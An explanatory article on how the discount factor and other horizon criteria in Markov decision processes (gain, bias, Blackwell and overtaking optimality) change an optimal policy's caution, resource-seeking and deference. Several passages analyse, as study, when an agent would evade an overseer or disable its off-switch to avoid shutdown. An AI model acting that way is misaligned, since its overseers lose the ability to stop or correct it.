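# How the choice of planning horizon changes the safety of optimal policies

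## What is a planning horizon, and why could it matter for safety?

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent considers outcomes when deciding what to do. In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions one after another, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a household deciding how much to save. Two agents with the same goal and the same knowledge can behave in opposite ways if one considers the next ten steps and the other the next thousand. This matters for AI safety because several behaviours that people hope for or fear in capable systems (avoiding disasters, accumulating resources, resisting shutdown) require a sacrifice now for a benefit that comes later, if at all.

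In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that agents that plan over long horizons have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control, and that regulators should bar developers from building sufficiently capable ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the leading arguments for AI power-seeking too weak to support the catastrophic conclusions that people draw from them. With a small mathematical model, we can isolate the effect of the horizon by changing it while keeping everything else about the agent the same.

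### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes one of the actions available in its current state and receives a numerical reward. The next state is then random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, and most of the theory concerns finite ones.

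A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual score is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to just under 1. At γ = 0.5 a reward three steps away counts an eighth as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0 only the current step counts, and the agent is myopic. A policy's value at a state is the expected discounted sum from that state on, and a policy is optimal for a given γ if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy of this simple kind, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note; randomising or keeping a memory of past states would gain the agent nothing.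 The word "optimal" is about scores only. It leaves open whether any training procedure would find the policy.

Discounting also keeps the sum finite. Without it, an endless stream of 1s and an endless stream of 2s both add up to infinity, so we can't choose between them by comparing their sums. Some criteria avoid discounting, but they are more complicated.

### Three things called a horizon

"Horizon" can refer to at least three ways of weighting future rewards, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare in *Time Consistent Discounting*. With a discount factor, every future reward counts, but the weights shrink by the same ratio at each step. With a fixed lifetime, rewards count in full up to a certain date and not at all after it, so an agent with a lifetime of 100 steps has 10 left at step 90. With a moving window, rewards count in full if they fall within a set number of steps from the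 present, so an agent with a 100-step window still looks 100 steps ahead at step 90, and at step 10,000.

Unlike the other two, the moving window can make an agent keep changing its plan. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can either wait or collect a one-off reward that grows with waiting. The reward is worth 1/2 at once, 2/3 after one wait, 3/4 after two, and so on, approaching 1. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. One step later it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and it goes on like this forever, collecting nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to wait twice and then take the 3/4, because the discounted value of 0.81 × 3/4 (about 0.61) is higher than that of stopping one step earlier (0.60) or one step later (0.58). This plan is still the best one when the agent reaches the third step, so it collects the reward.

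Theorists call this property time consistency. An agent with a fixed lifetime has it too, although its best action in a given state may change as the end approaches. The moving window's defect rarely causes problems in practice. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs routinely search to a fixed depth and seldom perform worse as a result, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

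### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

A discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight but never zero weight, so the horizon it creates is a matter of degree. The usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to this number, so a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth as much to the agent as 1/(1−γ) steps at full weight. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100, and 0.999 gives 1,000. The horizon grows much faster as γ approaches 1, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900 steps, compared with 8 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

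Rewards beyond this number of steps still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers to count the steps until half the weight has passed, which gives 7 for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. He points out that, on either measure, some task will always need a longer horizon than the agent has. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

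Sometimes γ reflects a real preference, as when a business weighs this year's income against next year's. Often, though, engineers include it for reasons that have little to do with what anyone values. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention applications in which γ merely helps an algorithm converge or reduces the noise in its estimates. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, shows that when an agent has estimated its model of the world from data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) had simulated agents collect 40 rewards on a grid and found that the best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were tightly clustered and about 32 when they were scattered. In other grid tasks, horizons of 128 steps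 or more did well.

People often tune the discount factor γ for performance. If a system's caution or obedience depends on γ, someone can change its safety while trying to make it learn faster.

### A safe action, a risky action and a switch point

The safety of an optimal policy can depend on the planning horizon even in a simple problem where an agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 per step and is harmless. The risky action gives 2 per step, but each use has probability p of causing permanent ruin, after which every reward is 0. The agent knows all of this, including p.

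Always playing safe is worth 1/(1−γ). For the risky policy, call the value V. The agent receives 2 now, and with probability 1−p it survives to face the same situation one step later, so

V = 2 + γ(1−p)V, which gives V = 2/(1−γ(1−p)).

Mixtures of the two need no separate check. As long as the agent survives it is in the same state, so whichever action is best once is best every time. The risky policy wins when 2(1−γ) is greater than 1−γ(1−p), and this simplifies to

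γ < 1/(1+p).

That boundary is a switch point, a discount factor at which the set of optimal policies changes. For p = 0.01, it is about 0.990.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of safe policy | Value of risky policy (p = 0.01) | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 18.3 | risky |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100.5 | risky |
| 0.995 | 200 | 200 | 133.8 | safe |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 182.0 | safe |

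The reward function, the hazard and the agent's knowledge of the hazard are the same in every row; only γ differs. An agent with γ = 0.995 never takes the risky action. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes it at every step until it is ruined, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500.

The term γ(1−p) explains why the switch falls where it does. A constant chance of ruin has exactly the same effect as extra discounting, because a future reward is worth less in proportion to the chance that the agent dies before collecting it. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) develops this equivalence at length. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a 1 per cent hazard lowers the combined factor to 0.9801 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. The risky action doubles the reward but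 very nearly halves the effective horizon, so the two policies almost tie. The hazard removes more than half of a longer horizon and less than half of a shorter one.

The agent switches to playing safe when its effective horizon passes 1 + 1/p steps, which is slightly longer than the average time to ruin. An agent must therefore be very patient to guard against rare disasters. With a one-in-a-million chance of ruin per step, it plays safe only if its effective horizon exceeds a million steps.

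Unlike in the previous example, the optimal choice can switch more than once as the horizon grows. Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where going left pays 10 at once, while going right pays nothing, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. Agents with very short or fairly long horizons therefore go left. Those in between go right because they give enough weight to the gain of 50 but heavily discount the loss that follows.

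### Caution, resource acquisition and deference

The safe policy in the hazard example is an instance of caution, which means giving up reward to avoid a risk of irreversible loss. Resource acquisition means giving up reward now to reach states from which the agent can do more later. Examples include saving money and spending a week getting access to more computers before starting the job. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Thorstad criticizes, is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue resources like these because they help with almost any goal.

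Deference means leaving humans able to stop, pause or correct the agent, and complying when they do. It is close to what the field calls corrigibility. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues. Under that definition, the agent must switch off on command, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair a broken shutdown button (or at least report it), and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even while it builds new subsystems.

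Whether any of the three is safe depends on what the humans concerned want, and an agent can carefully protect the wrong thing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. If its designers add a penalty for any irreversible departure from the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the human eating it would be irreversible. Without the penalty, the agent performs well.

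Resource acquisition is just as hard to judge without knowing its extent and whom it harms. For example, Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month but would not rob a bank, though both would bring him money.

A deferential agent can obey every shutdown order and still do harm. It may mislead the human so that they never give the order, or make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be worse than letting it run. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent leaves the human no worse off in expectation than a neutral baseline if three conditions hold: the agent obeys, the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and shutdown itself does no harm on average. The last two conditions and the result are defined in terms of the human's utility, not the agent's reward.

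In the hazard example, "ruin" means only that the agent's reward stops. Suppose it stops because a human overseer switches the agent off. An agent with γ above 1/(1+p) will then give up half its income to avoid a 1 per cent chance per step of being switched off. Such an agent will follow the overseer's rules if that is the safe action, but it will evade the overseer if the safe action is to work where the overseer cannot reach the switch. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses a variant in which the agent can permanently disable the switch by giving up one step's reward. With the same 1 per cent hazard, doing so is optimal for any discount factor above about 0.91, an effective horizon of only 11 steps.

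## How can rewards be compared without discounting them?

Every comparison in the hazard example depends on a discount factor, and for a long-lived system the natural value is often very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) considers a process that takes one decision an hour and has a 70 per cent chance of still running after 20 years. If the discount factor γ represents only the chance of surviving to the next step, it is about 0.999998, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 490,000 steps, or 56 years. With γ so close to 1, a designer may well prefer not to discount rewards at all.

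Undiscounted rewards are hard to compare because their totals usually diverge. The totals for the endless streams of 1s and 2s grow without limit, while the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … give running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so there is no final figure to compare in either case. Mathematicians have dealt with this by replacing the total with a sequence of finer and finer scores, starting with a simple average.

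### Gain, the long-run average

The gain of a policy is its average reward per step over an ever longer run:

gain = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]

where E stands for the expected value. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace this score to Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming. In a finite MDP the limit exists for every policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. The stream of 2s has gain 2, the stream of 1s has gain 1, and the alternating stream has gain 0. A policy is gain-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any starting state.

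In the hazard example, the safe policy has gain 1. The risky policy gives a reward of 2 per step until ruin, but ruin is certain eventually, so the policy's gain is 0. This holds for any chance of ruin p above zero, even one in a trillion. Taking the risky action once and then playing safe forever is also worse than never taking it, with an expected gain of 0.99 when p = 0.01. A gain-optimal agent therefore refuses every gamble of this kind.

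Losses that end are another matter. Compare the streams

5, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, …

One stream of rewards starts with 5 and another with 0, and both continue with 1s forever. After 1,000 steps their averages are 1.004 and 0.999. After a million steps they are 1.000004 and 0.999999, and in the limit both are exactly 1. This limit is called the gain, and a difference of 5 at the first step, or even 5 million, has no effect on it. Delay doesn't lower the gain either, since a stream of a million 0s followed by 1s forever also has gain 1.

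Lewis and Puterman, in *Bias Optimality*, call the gain "underselective" for this reason. They give the example of a warehouse manager who wants the best long-run average cost and has found several reordering rules that achieve it. The manager could follow any other rule for any finite time, then switch to one of these, and still achieve the optimal average. Reinhardt and colleagues raise the same objection from engineering practice, where the costs a system incurs before it reaches its steady state matter. They use a simple model of an energy store whose owner buys power at twice the price at which they sell it. An owner who starts with a full store can sell that initial charge only once, so the sale adds nothing to the long-run average.

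### Bias, the part that the average leaves out

To recover the missing part, subtract the gain from each reward and add up what is left:

bias = E[(r₀ − gain) + (r₁ − gain) + (r₂ − gain) + …]

For 5, 1, 1, … the differences are 4, 0, 0, …, so the bias is 4. For 0, 1, 1, … the differences are −1, 0, 0, …, so the bias is −1. The stream that starts with a million 0s has a bias of −1,000,000, because each step of delay lowers the bias by 1.

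Sometimes this sum doesn't converge. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have gain 1/2, and the running sums of the differences alternate between 1/2 and 0. The standard remedy is to take the long-run average of the running sums, which gives a bias of 1/4. The rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, … have a bias of −1/4. Starting with the 1 is therefore better by half a unit, which seems reasonable because the total reward from the first stream alternates between being one higher than the total from the second and being equal to it.

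A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the gain-optimal policies. The restriction to gain-optimal policies is essential because ranking by bias alone can favor a policy that leads to ruin. In the hazard example with p = 0.01, the risky policy has gain 0 and collects an expected total of 200 before ruin, so its bias is 200. The safe policy receives exactly its gain at every step, so its bias is 0.

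### How gain and bias fit into the discounted value

Gain and bias are closely tied to discounting, even though neither definition mentions it. For any fixed policy in a finite MDP, and any starting state,

discounted value = gain/(1−γ) + bias + e(γ)

where the error e(γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The gain is multiplied by the effective horizon, while the bias enters once, at full weight.

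The two streams above satisfy this formula exactly. At γ = 0.99, 5, 1, 1, … is worth 100 + 4 = 104 and 0, 1, 1, … is worth 100 − 1 = 99. At γ = 0.999, the values are 1,004 and 999. The gap is 5 at every discount factor, but it is a shrinking share of the total, so it does not affect the gain. For the risky policy, the formula without the error term gives 0 + 200 = 200, while the true value is 182 at γ = 0.999 and about 198 at γ = 0.9999. Between the same two discount factors, the safe policy's value rises from 1,000 to 10,000. As the horizon grows, any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias.

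The error term has a structure of its own. Write ρ for (1−γ)/γ, which is the interest rate that corresponds to the discount factor γ. The full formula is then

discounted value = (1+ρ) × (y₋₁/ρ + y₀ + ρy₁ + ρ²y₂ + …)

where y₋₁ is the gain, y₀ is the bias, and y₁, y₂ and so on are higher-order biases. Mathematicians call a series of this kind, which includes a negative power, a Laurent series. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define each higher bias by a recipe that repeats: treat the previous bias, with its sign reversed, as if it were a reward, and add it up along the policy's path. Since ρ shrinks as γ approaches 1, each term matters less than the one before it.

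### Veinott's ladder and Blackwell optimality

Arthur Veinott turned this series into a family of criteria. A policy π* is n-discount optimal, for n = −1, 0, 1, 2, …, if for every starting state and every rival policy π

limit, as γ → 1, of (1−γ)⁻ⁿ × (value of π* − value of π) ≥ 0.

The factor in front determines how small a gap in value can count. At n = −1 it multiplies the gap by 1−γ, so only a difference in gain remains in the limit. At n = 0 the factor is 1, so a finite difference also counts. At n = 1 it divides the gap by 1−γ, so even a gap that vanishes in the limit can count, provided it doesn't vanish too fast. The table shows the effect on four pairs of reward streams, with the better stream first.

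| Streams compared | Gap in discounted value | Limit at n = −1 | Limit at n = 0 | Limit at n = 1 | Limit at n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, … and 1, 1, 1, … | 1/(1−γ) | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 5, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … | 5 | 0 | 5 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … | 1−γ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … (then only 0s) and 0, 2, 0, 0, … | (1−γ)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the limit is 0, the two streams tie and both pass. Passing at n = −1 is the same as gain optimality, and at n = 0 it is bias optimality. A policy that passes at one level also passes at every lower one, so the set of optimal policies never grows as n rises.

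The third pair shows how bias optimality differs from any stricter criterion. Both streams have gain 0 and bias 1, because each gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterward. With discounting, the first is worth 1 and the second γ, so the first is better at every discount factor below 1, but a bias-optimal agent may take either. In the fourth pair, one stream gives 1 now and 1 two steps later, while the other gives 2 at the step in between. These streams are tied not only on gain and bias but also at the next level.

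Blackwell optimality is at the top of the ladder. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some discount factor γ* below 1 such that, for every γ from γ* up to 1, no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. Every finite MDP has at least one such policy. Veinott showed that a policy is Blackwell-optimal exactly when it passes every test on the ladder. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, he also showed that a policy that passes the test at n equal to the number of states passes all the higher ones, so there is no need to check infinitely many tests.

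The levels also differ in how far a policy can fall short of the best discounted value. For a policy that is only gain-optimal, the shortfall stays bounded as γ approaches 1 but need not shrink to zero. In the second row of the table, it stays at 5. For a bias-optimal policy, the shortfall goes to zero, and *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines bias optimality by this property. For a Blackwell-optimal policy, the shortfall is exactly zero once γ is high enough.

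This theory took about a decade to work out. In the abstract of his 1962 paper *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica), David Blackwell credits Howard with solving the discounted problem and calls the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult". Blackwell treated the undiscounted case as the limit of discounted ones. His paper introduced the formula with gain, bias and a vanishing error, and proposed looking for policies that are optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) also credits Blackwell with the bias.

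Veinott (1966), in *On Finding Optimal Policies in Discrete Dynamic Programming with No Discounting*, then addressed how to compute bias-optimal policies. He also proposed a criterion that needs no discount factor. Under it, the better policy is the one whose running totals of reward, averaged over longer and longer horizons, have the higher limit. This criterion is related to overtaking optimality, which compares the running totals directly. Veinott conjectured that some fixed rule is always optimal by his criterion, and Denardo and Miller (1968) proved it in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. The hierarchy of n-discount criteria followed in 1969.

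### Computing these policies from a known model

When the model is known, one can find a gain-optimal policy by solving two equations in order. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, set them out for the general case, in which the best achievable gain may differ from state to state. Write g(s) for that best gain from state s, p(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r(s,a) for the expected reward. The first equation is

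g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) g(s′)

and the second, in which a ranges only over the actions that achieve the maximum in the first, is

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′)].

The first equation contains no rewards. It removes any action that lowers the average the agent can expect from then on. In the hazard example, the best gain is 1 for a surviving agent and 0 for a ruined one, so the risky action has an expected gain of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. This is less than 1, so the equation removes the action before its reward of 2 is considered. The second equation compares rewards among the remaining actions. Suppose the agent can take 5 or 0 in one state and then receives 1s forever. If h is set to 0 for the state that gives the 1s, the equation for the first state is 1 + h = max(5, 0). The agent takes the 5, so the bias h is 4.

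The second equation has infinitely many solutions for h, and some of them lead to policies that are gain-optimal but wasteful. A two-state example from Yu and Heidt shows this. At state x, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 per step, or move to state z, for a reward of 1 on the move and 0 per step afterwards. Every policy has gain 0. With h(z) = 0, the second equation becomes h(x) = max(h(x), 1), which is true for any h(x) of 1 or more. At h(x) = 7, only staying achieves the maximum, so a policy that never collects the reward of 1 satisfies both equations.

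A third equation repairs this:

h(s) + y(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) y(s′)

where a now ranges over the actions that survive the second. If h(x) = 7, the agent must stay, and the equation reads 7 + y(x) = y(x), which is impossible. Only h(x) = 1 works, and then the agent must leave. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* follows this pattern, breaking the task into three simple decision problems in sequence. A standard method is enough for each one. Further equations of the same form lead up the ladder to Blackwell optimality.

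One standard method, policy iteration, starts with any policy and computes its gain, bias and higher biases. It then looks for a state where another action would do better, comparing actions on gain first and using each later number only to break ties. It switches to the better action and repeats. Each round improves the policy, and a finite MDP has only finitely many policies, so the process must stop. Veinott developed a version that works for any level of the ladder. Boone and Tuynman say the method's main weakness is its reliance on recognising exact ties. Two actions must have exactly equal gain before their biases can be compared, and a small numerical error can make equal gains look different.

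*Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) uses linear programming to find the optimal policies over the whole range of discount factors, and gives another procedure for finding a Blackwell-optimal policy. The method leaves γ as a symbol, so a policy's discounted value is a rational function, meaning one polynomial in γ divided by another. The usual algorithm for linear programs still works because it only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares, all of which can be done with rational functions. Near γ = 1, two of these functions can be compared by treating 1−γ as a positive quantity smaller than any positive ordinary number. This does the ladder's comparisons in a single step, because 1/(1−γ) is then larger than any constant, and any positive constant is larger than any multiple of 1−γ.

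Researchers are still improving these methods. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Strong and n-Present-Value Optimal Policies* frames the problem in terms of interest rates close to zero and uses "strong" optimality as another name for Blackwell optimality. *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) returns to the symbolic approach and gives new running-time guarantees. One can also solve the ordinary discounted problem with a very high discount factor γ. But Denis points out that even if γ is high enough, a policy that is only approximately optimal at that γ may not be gain-optimal, because a good policy and a bad one can have almost the same discounted value.

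### Learning them from experience

Ties are a worse problem for an agent that has to learn the model from data. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two states. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in state 2 gives 2 + θ per step, where θ is a small unknown number. Moving from state 2 to state 1 gives a reward of 3, and moving back gives 0. If θ is exactly 0, staying in either state has the same gain, and the bias-optimal policy is to settle in state 1, collecting the 3 on the way if the agent starts in state 2. If θ is slightly positive, the agent should settle in state 2 and forgo the 3. No amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0 rather than slightly positive.

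Solving an estimated model as if the estimates were exact fails when θ = 0, because random errors make the estimate of θ positive about half the time, however much data the agent has. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm therefore treats two actions as tied if their estimated scores differ by less than a tolerance, which it reduces slowly as data accumulate. With enough data, the estimation errors fall well below the tolerance, so the algorithm still recognizes true ties, while any real difference eventually exceeds the tolerance. They prove that the chance of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero at every level of the ladder, including Blackwell optimality.

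The agent may still be unable to tell when it has found an optimal policy. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop after finitely many steps, with a guarantee of being right at its chosen confidence level, only if exactly one policy satisfies the first two equations. The condition is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, which is somewhat surprising because Blackwell optimality is the strictest of the three and gain optimality the loosest.

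These results assume that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can undo any mistake. This excludes the hazard example and much of what matters for safety. Yu and Heidt drop the assumption. They argue that it fails in almost any real system where some decisions are irrevocable, and give the example of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up. Their basic algorithm needs to know in advance which states each action can lead to. It sorts the states into regions where the agent can remain indefinitely, learns the best average reward within each region, and works out when to stay and when to leave. They prove that it settles on gain-optimal policies after a finite time.

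However, the basic algorithm can lose reward early on. Yu and Heidt show this by changing the reward for leaving state x in the two-state example from 1 to −1. Leaving and staying still have the same gain, and the algorithm computes identical scores in both versions, so it has no basis for avoiding the penalty in one or collecting the reward in the other. A second algorithm approximately solves the pair of equations for gain, and a third is designed to achieve near-optimal bias by using discounted problems as approximations. In their experiments, both consistently did better than the basic algorithm in the early stages.

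### What a gain-optimal agent is free to do

Suppose that an agent runs a chemical plant, and its reward function subtracts a million units for a toxic spill. After a spill, the plant and the agent's rewards return to normal. Policies that cause no spills, one spill or a thousand spills then all have the same gain, or long-run average reward. An agent that is merely gain-optimal may therefore do anything for a finite time, including harm, as long as it doesn't lose access to the best long-run average. The gain criterion neither favours nor penalises this harm, so the agent's behaviour depends on how its algorithm breaks ties.

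The same agent would refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of permanently losing its reward. It is indifferent to finite losses, and which losses count as finite depends on the reward function rather than on what happens to people. If a spill kills someone, the harm is permanent, but a reward function that records it as a single penalty makes it a finite loss. A penalty of just 0.001 on every later step would lower the gain, and the agent would avoid the spill whenever doing so kept the gain at its old level.

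Discounted agents do not share this indifference, because an avoidable loss of a million units at the next step, with nothing gained in return, lowers the discounted value at every γ above 0. Blackwell-optimal agents therefore avoid it, and so do bias-optimal ones. But both still compare policies by gain first. Suppose the spill lets the plant earn an extra 0.001 per step forever, starting one step after the charge. A discounted agent accepts this trade only if its effective horizon exceeds about a billion steps, while a bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal agent accepts it at any finite charge.

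## What does it mean for one policy to overtake another?

In the chemical plant example, the policy that allows the spill starts a million units behind and then gains 0.001 per step. It catches up after a billion steps and stays ahead from then on. Economists say such a policy overtakes its rival. This comparison uses only the running totals of expected reward up to each date, without a discount factor or a long-run average.

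Write S_T(π) for the expected total reward of policy π over the first T steps. A policy π* is overtaking-optimal if, from every starting state and against every rival π,

lim inf, as T → ∞, of [S_T(π*) − S_T(π)] ≥ 0.

The "lim inf" is the lowest level that the lead keeps returning to in the long run. The policy may trail for any finite time, but any shortfall must shrink toward zero as time goes on.

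### From Ramsey's savings problem to Markov decision processes

The idea grew out of Ramsey's (1928) question, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, of how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts for ever. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and refused to do it. Without discounting, many plans give infinite total enjoyment, so he measured how far each plan falls short of Bliss, his name for the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment. The best plan minimises the total shortfall, which can be finite only if the plan reaches or approaches Bliss. Subtracting the gain from each reward to compute a bias works in much the same way.

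Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, times the utility of an extra pound spent now, should equal the current shortfall from Bliss. In his illustration, a family earns £500 a year. If it spends £200, it enjoys 3 units of utility against a Bliss of 8, and spending an extra pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this rate of saving is far higher than anyone would normally suggest. He thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars or earthquakes would destroy the savings.

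Later economists wanted to compare plans more generally. In the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans reported that no utility function over all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also meet other standard requirements. One can still compare plans in pairs, as the overtaking criterion does. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* credits this criterion to Hiroshi Atsumi and to von Weizsäcker's *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965), and a refinement of it to David Gale (1967).

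*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) compares the two versions. Von Weizsäcker's requires the better plan's running total to be at least as high as the other plan's at every date after some point. Gale's also allows it to fall short by an amount that shrinks to zero, as in the formula above. The two criteria disagree about the stream ½, ¼, ⅛, … and the same stream delayed by one step, 0, ½, ¼, …. The first stream's running total is always higher, by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, so von Weizsäcker's criterion ranks it above the second. Gale's ranks them equally, since both add up to 1.

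The terminology varies between papers. Gale (1968), in *A mathematical theory of optimal economic development*, says that a plan "catches up" with another if it meets the looser condition, and "overtakes" it only if its total is strictly higher at every date from some point on. He calls a plan optimal if it catches up with all others and strongly optimal if it overtakes them all. In the MDP literature, "overtaking optimality" usually refers to the looser condition. There is also a weak form, which requires only that no other policy overtake the one in question. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, study a version of it in which a policy qualifies unless some other policy has a strictly higher total at every date from some point on.

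Gale also showed that there may be no optimal plan. Suppose uneaten grain doubles at each step and each unit eaten is worth 1. Any plan that eats a unit at step 10 is worse than one that eats two units at step 11 instead. The same is true at every step, but a plan that never eats gets nothing. Discounting makes an optimal plan possible only if γ is at most ½, because otherwise the grain grows faster than discounting reduces its value.

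*On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* proves that overtaking-optimal plans exist in a broad class of control problems, under assumptions that include convexity. Gale's grain economy shows that convexity alone is not enough. That example needs an unlimited stock, and so infinitely many states. In finite MDPs, overtaking-optimal policies can fail to exist for a different reason.

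### A finite problem with no overtaking-optimal policy

Suppose that a machine earns 1 at one step and costs 1 in maintenance at the next, for ever. Its owner can run it or sell it at once for ½. The two reward streams are

1, −1, 1, −1, … and ½, 0, 0, 0, …

Running the machine gives totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, while selling it gives a total of ½ at every date. Running is alternately ahead by ½ and behind by ½, so neither policy overtakes the other. These are the only two policies, so none is overtaking-optimal.

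In *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson (2020) adapts a similar example from Denardo and Miller (1968). The agent can start the reward stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … now, or take a reward of c and start the stream one step later. For any c between 0 and 2, no policy is overtaking-optimal.

There may be no overtaking-optimal policy even when the process has no fixed cycle, as in an example by Brown cited in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999). The paper adds an example where a strong form of the criterion fails even if the agent may only use policies that assign a fixed action to each state.

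The weak form can be satisfied in more cases. Flesch and colleagues prove that some policy always satisfies it when each action has only one possible outcome and the agent doesn't randomise. When chance is involved, sometimes no policy does. One of their examples works like an interest-free loan. The agent can wait at no cost or borrow 1, and after borrowing there is an even chance at each step that the lender demands repayment. At any late date, the agent's expected total equals the chance that the loan is still outstanding. Borrowing one step later doubles that chance, so every plan to borrow does worse than a slightly later one, and never borrowing does worse than all of them.

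How the loan is judged depends heavily on which version one uses. All these expected totals approach zero, so every plan is equally good under the looser condition in the formula. An agent that discounts with any γ between 0 and 1 borrows immediately, because the money arrives before the bill.

### Average overtaking

Veinott's 1966 criterion, now known as average overtaking, deals with a lead that keeps changing hands by averaging it over time:

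lim inf, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × Σ [S_t(π*) − S_t(π)] ≥ 0, summing over t = 1, …, T.

In the machine example, the lead from running the machine over selling it is ½, −½, ½, −½, …. The average lead tends to 0, so the two policies tie on average. With discounting, running the machine is worth 1 − γ + γ² − … = 1/(1+γ), while selling it is worth ½. Running is therefore worth 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99. It is better than selling at every discount factor below 1, so it is the only Blackwell-optimal policy, though its advantage shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

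Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, proved that in finite MDPs a policy is average-overtaking-optimal exactly when it is bias-optimal (0-discount optimal). For policies that assign a fixed action to each state, this is because the total expected reward after T steps equals T times the gain, plus the bias, plus a remainder that either dies out or cycles around zero. Averaging removes the remainder, so only gain and bias affect the comparison. With infinitely many states or actions, Jonsson notes, average-overtaking optimality still implies 0-discount optimality, but the reverse may fail.

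Changing the machine's sale price shows how much each criterion leaves open.

| Sale price | Overtaking | Average overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | run | run | run |
| 0.4 | incomparable | run | run |
| 0.5 | incomparable | tie | run |
| 0.6 | incomparable | sell | sell |
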